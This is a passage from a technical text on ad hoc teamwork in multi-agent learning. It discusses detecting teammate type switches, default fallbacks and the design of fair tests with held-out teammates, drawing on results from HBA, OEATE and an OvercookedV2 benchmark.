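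Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents*, reset the learner's beliefs when a detector finds that the teammate has switched types, so that the learner uses only evidence since the switch. The detector builds a grid of the probabilities of the teammate's recent actions under each type, with a row for each type and a column for each step. When the teammate switches, the high probabilities move from one row to another. A convolutional neural network classifies the grid as showing no switch or a switch between a particular pair of types, which gives 31 possible answers for six types.

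In their tests, two predators had to catch the same one of six stationary prey, and the teammate's type was the prey it was chasing. A predator that started a capture could no longer move, so choosing the wrong prey could ruin the task. Accuracy depended heavily on how many steps the detector could see:

| Steps in the window | Accuracy | Mean squared error in the time of the switch |
|---|---|---|
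| 20 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 16 | 72% | 2.4 |
| 14 | 53% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 22% | 4.2 |

With a 20-step detection window, the team finished faster than with a learner that ignored possible switches. With a window of 14 or 10 steps, the team was slower than with that learner, and it was slowest with an existing Bayesian detector. When the teammate never switched, the 20-step detector did no measurable harm, but the two shortest windows and the Bayesian detector again slowed the team down.

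A longer window also delays the response, because the detector tests for a switch in the middle of the window. With a 20-step window, it reacts about ten steps late. In the small game, that delay would lose about 7 instead of 60, while a false alarm might lose only 0.26, from one round of Safe. A designer should therefore choose the window according to the relative losses from late and false alarms in the task.

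Albrecht and Ramamoorthy discount old evidence instead of using a detection step. Their time-weighted posterior multiplies each term of the sum posterior by a weight that falls to zero after about ten rounds. In a foraging test where the teammate changed type every 10 to 20 steps, the learner was as efficient as one that always knew the current type. This posterior also helped when the true types were missing. In the hardest simulation, the learner was more than three times as efficient as the algorithms without types when it used the time-weighted posterior, and more than twice as efficient when it used the product posterior. The time-weighted posterior probably did better because it can quickly return to a type that fits only some situations.

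Fading also discards useful evidence. With a steady 0.9 teammate, a learner in the small game would play Safe about a quarter of the time if it used a plain sum over the last ten rounds.

Detection is appropriate when one known type predicts the teammate's actions well until some round, then predicts them badly, and another known type predicts the later actions well. Ravula and colleagues assume that the set includes every type the teammate may switch to. If it doesn't, the detector can still only report a switch to a type in the set, or no switch. With a steady 0.6 teammate, for example, it could mistake lucky and unlucky runs for switches between the 0.9 and 0.2 types. Frequent resets are therefore a sign that a type may be missing.

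### Falling back on a default

A learner should stop relying on its types if revised models keep failing to predict new actions, if its average payoff falls clearly below the maximin value, or if too little time is left to make up the payoff lost while learning. In the small game, it would fall back to Safe, which guarantees 1 per round.

A learner can keep trying to revise its model after falling back. In the small game, even when it plays Safe, the learner sees whether its teammate was ready to help, so it can keep updating a counting model and return to Joint when the estimated rate is clearly above 0.714. If it could see the teammate's choice only by playing Joint, falling back would also cut off the evidence, so it would be more important to try all the easy repairs first.

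A learner that falls back by mistake loses 0.26 per round with a 0.9 teammate and 0.40 with one who helps only after Joint. It cannot detect the mistake from its payoff, because Safe always earns 1. It would detect the 0.9 teammate from the background count, but not the one who waits for Joint. To detect that teammate, it could play Joint once every 50 rounds and see whether the teammate helps in the next round. Each test would lose at most 1, or 2 per cent of what Safe would earn over 50 rounds, and after a successful test the learner would recover that loss within three further rounds of Joint.

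Other tasks need different defaults. In the matching task, if the learner chooses L or R by tossing a coin, the task ends in two rounds on average whatever the teammate does, so the learner can escape any critical set this way. Acting at random is riskier in the doorway task, because both players might enter at once. Where the maximin value is zero, as in the foraging task with items too heavy for one player, the learner should keep using the revised model that best predicts recent actions, or switch to a policy trained to work acceptably with many teammates.

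## Testing with teammates outside the set

A designer can test how a learner performs when a type is missing only by pairing it with teammates whose types are not in its hypothesised set. The result is easy to misread, because those teammates may closely resemble the hypothesised types, or the teammate's type may hardly matter in the task.

### Designing a fair test

A common weakness of these tests is that they hold out only random seeds. Ten teammates who all help with probability 0.9 in the small game with Safe and Joint produce ten different records but share one behaviour. If the teammates were trained by reinforcement learning, a new seed may or may not lead to new behaviour. Villin and colleagues' held-out cooks differed from the training cooks only in their seed, yet one learner's worst score fell from 225 to 66. With a separate set of benchmark cooks, its worst score hardly changed.

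It is safer to hold out whole behaviours, such as all the programs by one author or all the teammates from one training algorithm, and to measure how different they are. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* compares two policies $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ by the share of $N$ sampled states in which they choose different actions:

$$d(\pi_A, \pi_B) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \big[\pi_A(s) = \pi_B(s)\big]$$

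The bracket equals 1 if the actions agree and 0 otherwise. The benchmark's test teammates typically disagree with its training teammates in more than half of the states. For comparison, two players who each picked one of the six actions at random would disagree in five sixths of them. The sampled states come from games in which one player acts at random, so they may include few situations that only competent teams reach.

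The learner's score should also be compared with those of a learner that knows the true type and a learner that ignores types. In the small game, these could be playing the best response to the true type and always playing Safe. The table gives long-run average payoffs per round with five held-out teammates when HBA is given the 0.9 and 0.2 types.

| Held-out teammate | Knows the true type | HBA | Ignores types |
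|---|---|---|---|
| Helps 80% of the time | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Helps 60% of the time | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Helps 40% of the time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Helps only in odd rounds | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Helps only after Joint | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 1.14 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

HBA's types gain it 0.12 with the 80 per cent teammate and lose it 0.16 with the 60 per cent teammate. These differences nearly cancel in the means, which makes the types look useless. All three learners earn the same with the 40 per cent teammate, so that result can't be used to judge the types.

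Which teammate is worst depends on the measure. HBA earns least with the 60 per cent teammate, but it falls furthest short of the best response with the one who helps only after Joint. Both figures are worth reporting, since a low payoff may just mean that no agent could do well with that teammate. The lowest of many noisy averages is also low partly by chance, so the designer should rerun the worst cases with fresh random draws before relying on them.

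A good worst-case result proves less when fewer teammates are tested. If a learner does well with all 20 teammates drawn independently from some population, it could still fail with up to 14 per cent of that population, at 95 per cent confidence. *Assistax* (2025), a benchmark for assistive robotics, trains against 5 partners and tests against 625 unseen ones. If 625 independent draws produced no failure, the limit would be about 0.5 per cent. Neither limit applies to teammates from a different population.

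Efficiency, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy define as the average payoff per time step in completed tasks, can mislead too because it leaves out failed tasks. Suppose one learner completes only the easy half of its tasks, earning 1 per step, while another completes all of them, earning 1 per step in the easy half and 0.5 in the hard half. The first has an efficiency of 1 and the second only 0.75. Efficiency should therefore be reported with the completion rate, as Albrecht and Ramamoorthy do. They also gave every learner the same sequence of games and random numbers so that differences in luck would not obscure differences in skill.

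### Early tests with near misses

In one foraging test, teammates had limited sight but the hypothesised types did not. The learner and one teammate collected five items on an eight-by-eight grid. HBA finished all 1,000 tasks, whichever posterior it used. It was significantly more efficient with the time-weighted posterior than with the product posterior, even when the product covered only the nine most recent steps.

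Barrett and colleagues' test is more independent because students wrote the predators that served as teammates. When the learner had no model of its current teammates, it kept 93 per cent of its knowledge score, which measures prediction rather than captured prey. In the transfer tests, a model fitted to the current team still helped the learner catch more prey. The library of old models was therefore a good but imperfect substitute for the missing one.

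Even a learner that knows the true types may play far below the best possible level. In their hardest foraging simulation, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had six people each play all 1,000 games in the learner's place over seven days. The people finished every task, compared with 83 per cent for HBA, and the best of them was more efficient than a version of HBA that always knew its teammates' types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this partly to the people's greater ability to plan. The gap between HBA and its informed version measures how much performance HBA loses by not knowing the types, but better types would not close the gap between the informed version and the best possible play.

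### Removing the true types

Shafipour Yourdshahi, do Carmo Alves and colleagues (2022), in *On-line estimators for ad-hoc task execution*, tested sets from which they had deliberately left out every true type. Their algorithm, OEATE, is for teammates who choose one task after another, such as foragers choosing items. It judges types by the tasks that a teammate completes instead of by each separate action:

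1. For each teammate and each type, OEATE draws 100 random guesses of the type's parameters, such as skill level and sight radius. It then predicts from each guess which item the teammate will collect next.
2. When the teammate collects an item, each correct guess gains success points equal to the number of steps since its prediction. Each wrong guess gains failure points in the same way. Early predictions count for more because they are less likely to be lucky.
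3. OEATE deletes any guess with fewer success points than failure points.
4. It replaces most of the deleted guesses by recombining parameter values that have worked before. The rest are new random guesses.

The belief in a type is its share of all the success points $c_e$ held by the current guesses:

$$\Pr(\theta) = \frac{\sum_{e \in E_\theta} c_e}{\sum_{\theta'} \sum_{e \in E_{\theta'}} c_e}$$

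Here $E_\theta$ is the collection of guesses for type $\theta$. In Shafipour Yourdshahi and colleagues' worked example, the teammate collects an item four steps after the predictions. Two of the five guesses for one type are right and none are right for the other, so the belief in the first type rises to 8/(8 + 0) = 1 after a single item.

OEATE can lose this certainty more easily than the product posterior can. When a guess starts to fail, OEATE deletes it along with its points, and if no points remain for any type, it resets all types to equally likely. When the true type is missing, its type probabilities may therefore keep changing with whichever guesses have recently been right by chance.

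Shafipour Yourdshahi and colleagues prove that OEATE identifies the true type and parameters as the number of tasks grows. The proof assumes that the true type is in the set and that wrong guesses succeed only a limited number of times. The second assumption is hard to meet in foraging, because a type that seeks the nearest item and one that seeks the furthest lead to the same prediction whenever only one item is visible.

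In the trial with the true types removed, the learner worked with seven teammates on a 30-by-30 grid that held 20, 40, 60 or 80 items, with a new item appearing whenever the team collected one. Each run lasted 200 steps, and the researchers repeated it 20 times. The learner's two hypothesised types headed for the furthest visible item or the item with the highest sum of coordinates, while the real teammates headed for the nearest item or the one with the lowest sum. The hypothesised rules were the opposites of the true ones, which is a much larger error than a wrong sight radius.

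The paper's introduction claims that OEATE's type estimation and performance were similar or better in several cases, given the confidence intervals. The reported results support "similar" but not "better". POMCP, a planner that tracks many possible combinations of types and parameters, completed the most tasks on average. OEATE did better than the gradient and Bayesian estimators from Albrecht and Stone only with 80 items. None of these differences was statistically significant (p > 0.98).

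The trial could not have shown better type estimation. The paper defines estimation error as one minus the belief in the true type, and that error is 1 for every method when the true type isn't in the set.

A bigger problem is that knowing the type hardly improves performance on this task. When the true types were in the set, OEATE usually estimated types and parameters more accurately than the other methods in experiments that varied the number of items or the size of the grid, but the team didn't complete significantly more tasks. OEATE had its clearest lead in completed tasks with 15 teammates, although its type estimates there were no better than the gradient method's. Shafipour Yourdshahi and colleagues acknowledge that better knowledge of types did not always improve performance, and suggest that the classic benchmark tasks may be poorly suited to testing its value. If the team does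 no better when it knows the true type, removing that type from the set can't be expected to hurt performance, so the similar results are weak evidence that OEATE tolerates a missing type.

### Playing against people

The visitors to the 2012 science exhibition were almost certainly outside HBA's set. Of the five types for the prisoner's dilemma, only the pessimist ever defects against a player who always cooperates. It always defects in the first two rounds, then defects with probability 0.2 per round until it first cooperates. Under this type, the probability of a visitor defecting ten times in a row against a cooperating HBA is about one in 390,000.

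The comparison was well designed. Each of the 427 visitors served as their own control, playing one 20-round match against HBA and one against a learning algorithm without types, in random order and without knowing which was which. Of the visitors, 186 chose the prisoner's dilemma and 241 chose rock-paper-scissors. Their ages ranged from 9 to 72 and averaged about 17.

In both games, HBA's average total payoff was statistically indistinguishable from that of the other algorithm. However, HBA won more often in rock-paper-scissors and reached mutual cooperation more often in the prisoner's dilemma, which raised the combined payoff of both players. Whether the types helped therefore depends on whether the designer values the team's payoff or only the learner's own.

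HBA's most probable type also changed often in the prisoner's dilemma, with an average of 4.45 successive types per visitor, each lasting about five rounds. Whether any of these types fitted the visitors' play was not tested in the experiment, but a designer could check by running the behavioural hypothesis test on the recorded moves.

No one can compare HBA with a learner that knows a person's true type, but a simple fixed strategy can serve as a baseline. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random gives an expected payoff of zero against anyone. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy did not include a random player, so their comparison of the two programs doesn't show how much either gained by modelling the visitors.

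### Unseen teammates and unseen layouts

The tests described so far used small hand-written sets or libraries of a few dozen programs. The 2026 benchmark of in-context learning instead gives the learner training records from games with 80 teammates. Four algorithms for generating varied teammates, including L-BRDiv, produced these 80. The test teammates are 20 scripted cooks from four families, so whole kinds of behaviour are new to the learner. The two players play OvercookedV2, a version of the cooking game in which each player sees only a five-by-five area, the requested recipe changes after each delivery, and players lose points for a wrong delivery.

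The benchmark has two tracks, both with unseen teammates. The teammate track uses six familiar kitchen layouts, and the layout track uses two unseen layouts. The main learners are two transformers. Algorithm Distillation (AD) imitates the way another agent improved over many episodes, and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) predicts what an expert would do given the record so far. In the table, teammate-track scores are averages over the six layouts, and the families are ordered by how well they can cook on their own.

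| Family of test teammates | AD | DPT | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-aware | −3.5 | −3.7 | −1.0 |
| Territory | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Assembly line | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Utility-greedy | 27.4 | 27.0 | 25.6 |
| Mean | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

Almost all of the mean score comes from the most capable family of teammates. In four of the six layouts, both transformers score 40 with this family, but a learner pressing buttons at random scores between 35 and 40, so the teammate is evidently earning the points. With the least capable family, both transformers score lower than random play. Reporting only the mean would hide this, and without the random baseline a score of 40 would look like successful cooperation.

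The researchers found no simple explanation for the poor results. Returns in the last 20 of 100 episodes were little better than in the first 20, so the learners were not just slow to start. Larger models and longer training brought modest gains. Extending the history available to the transformers from 500 steps to 10,000 helped in some settings, but not enough for them to succeed in the hardest ones. A third model, trained directly for high returns, averaged 8.3, close to AD's 8.1.

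The results would be easier to interpret if the tables also included the score of a learner trained for each test teammate. A score of zero with a recipe-aware cook could mean that the transformer failed to adapt, or that no partner could achieve much with that cook. The benchmark trains a learner like this for every training teammate to collect its records, so a designer could use the same procedure for the test teammates. The results also come only from sequence models trained on past play, so they don't show how HBA would perform if the 80 training teammates were its types.

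On the layout track, random play averages 8.0, compared with 6.9 for DPT and 2.6 for AD. In one of the two layouts, when paired with the most capable family of teammates, random play scores 17.9, AD 3.3 and DPT 2.3. DPT and AD must have got in the way of a teammate who could have cooked better without them.

Because the teammates are unseen on both tracks, the layout track does not isolate the effect of a new layout. Isolating it would require a further test with familiar teammates in the new layouts. If the learner did well with familiar teammates but badly with new ones there, the new teammates would explain the failure. If it did badly with both, the layout alone could explain it.

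### Unfamiliar teammates or unfamiliar states?

A new teammate also changes which situations the learner encounters. Suppose a cook leaves onions on a counter that was always empty in training. The right move may be to pick one up, no matter who left it, but a neural network that has never seen onions there may do something useless. The team then scores badly even though the learner has not misjudged its teammate.

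In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue that failures with new partners in the original Overcooked game come largely from gaps in state coverage, and that the game is therefore unsuitable for testing coordination with new partners. This objection also applies to the Overcooked results for ROTATE, PopGen and the worst-case methods of Villin and colleagues. Learners in those tests may have improved because varied training teammates showed them more states, rather than because they became better at adapting to a partner.

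Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to make coordination matter more. It adds randomness and gives the players different information. Some of its tasks also require them to work out a shared protocol during play. They show that even exhaustive coverage of the states is not enough for players to coordinate well in it.

Using OvercookedV2 does not by itself rule out coverage as the cause of a failure. In one familiar layout of the 2026 benchmark, both transformers had negative average returns with all four families, while random play earned zero. The game deducts points for wrong deliveries, so the transformers may have mishandled the changing recipe regardless of their teammate. Giving them the teammate's actions reduced the losses but did not make their returns positive.

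A designer can check for coverage problems directly:

1. Record the states that the learner reaches with a held-out teammate.
2. Restart the game from those states with a familiar teammate in the held-out teammate's place.
3. Compare the learner's score with that of the familiar teammate's best response from the same states.

If the learner still does badly, unfamiliar states are enough to cause the failure. If it does well, the held-out teammate's behaviour is the more likely cause. The comparison needs the familiar teammate's best response because that teammate must be able to play sensibly from those states.

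HBA is less vulnerable to this problem when its types are hand-written rules, because it can apply the rules and plan in states it has never visited. Types learned from data are more vulnerable, since a decision tree fitted to past play may predict poorly in a state unlike any in that data. The small game has only one state, so unfamiliar states can't cause a loss there, and any loss must come from how the learner models its teammate.

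### Small and large departures

The tests don't show that a larger departure from the hypothesised types always causes a larger loss. On the eight-by-eight foraging grid, HBA finished every task when its types had the wrong sight radius. It finished 86 per cent of tasks when the possible teammates included learning algorithms and it had only a model learned during play. But all versions of HBA in that test had statistically equivalent completion rates, apparently including the one that knew the true type, so the teammates' learning seems to have caused the failures, rather than the missing type.

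In the 2026 benchmark, the researchers tested the transformers with both the scripted cooks and held-out teammates trained with the same kinds of algorithm as the familiar ones. The held-out teammates differed less from the familiar ones than the scripted cooks did, and in familiar layouts the transformers scored moderately better with them. However, the transformers still showed no strong improvement over successive episodes, which was the adaptation they were meant to learn.

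A designer can measure the effect of distance by changing a teammate gradually. In the small game, the designer can replace the 0.9 teammate with one who never helps in a random share $\lambda$ of rounds, so that the combined teammate helps with probability $0.9(1-\lambda)$. In the long run, HBA with the 0.9 and 0.2 types loses nothing until $\lambda$ reaches about 0.21, because Joint is still the best response. Its loss then grows to 0.19 per round at $\lambda = 0.36$. Beyond that point, HBA settles on the 0.2 type, correctly plays Safe and again loses nothing. A test with only the original teammate and the one who never helps would therefore miss the loss at intermediate values of $\lambda$.
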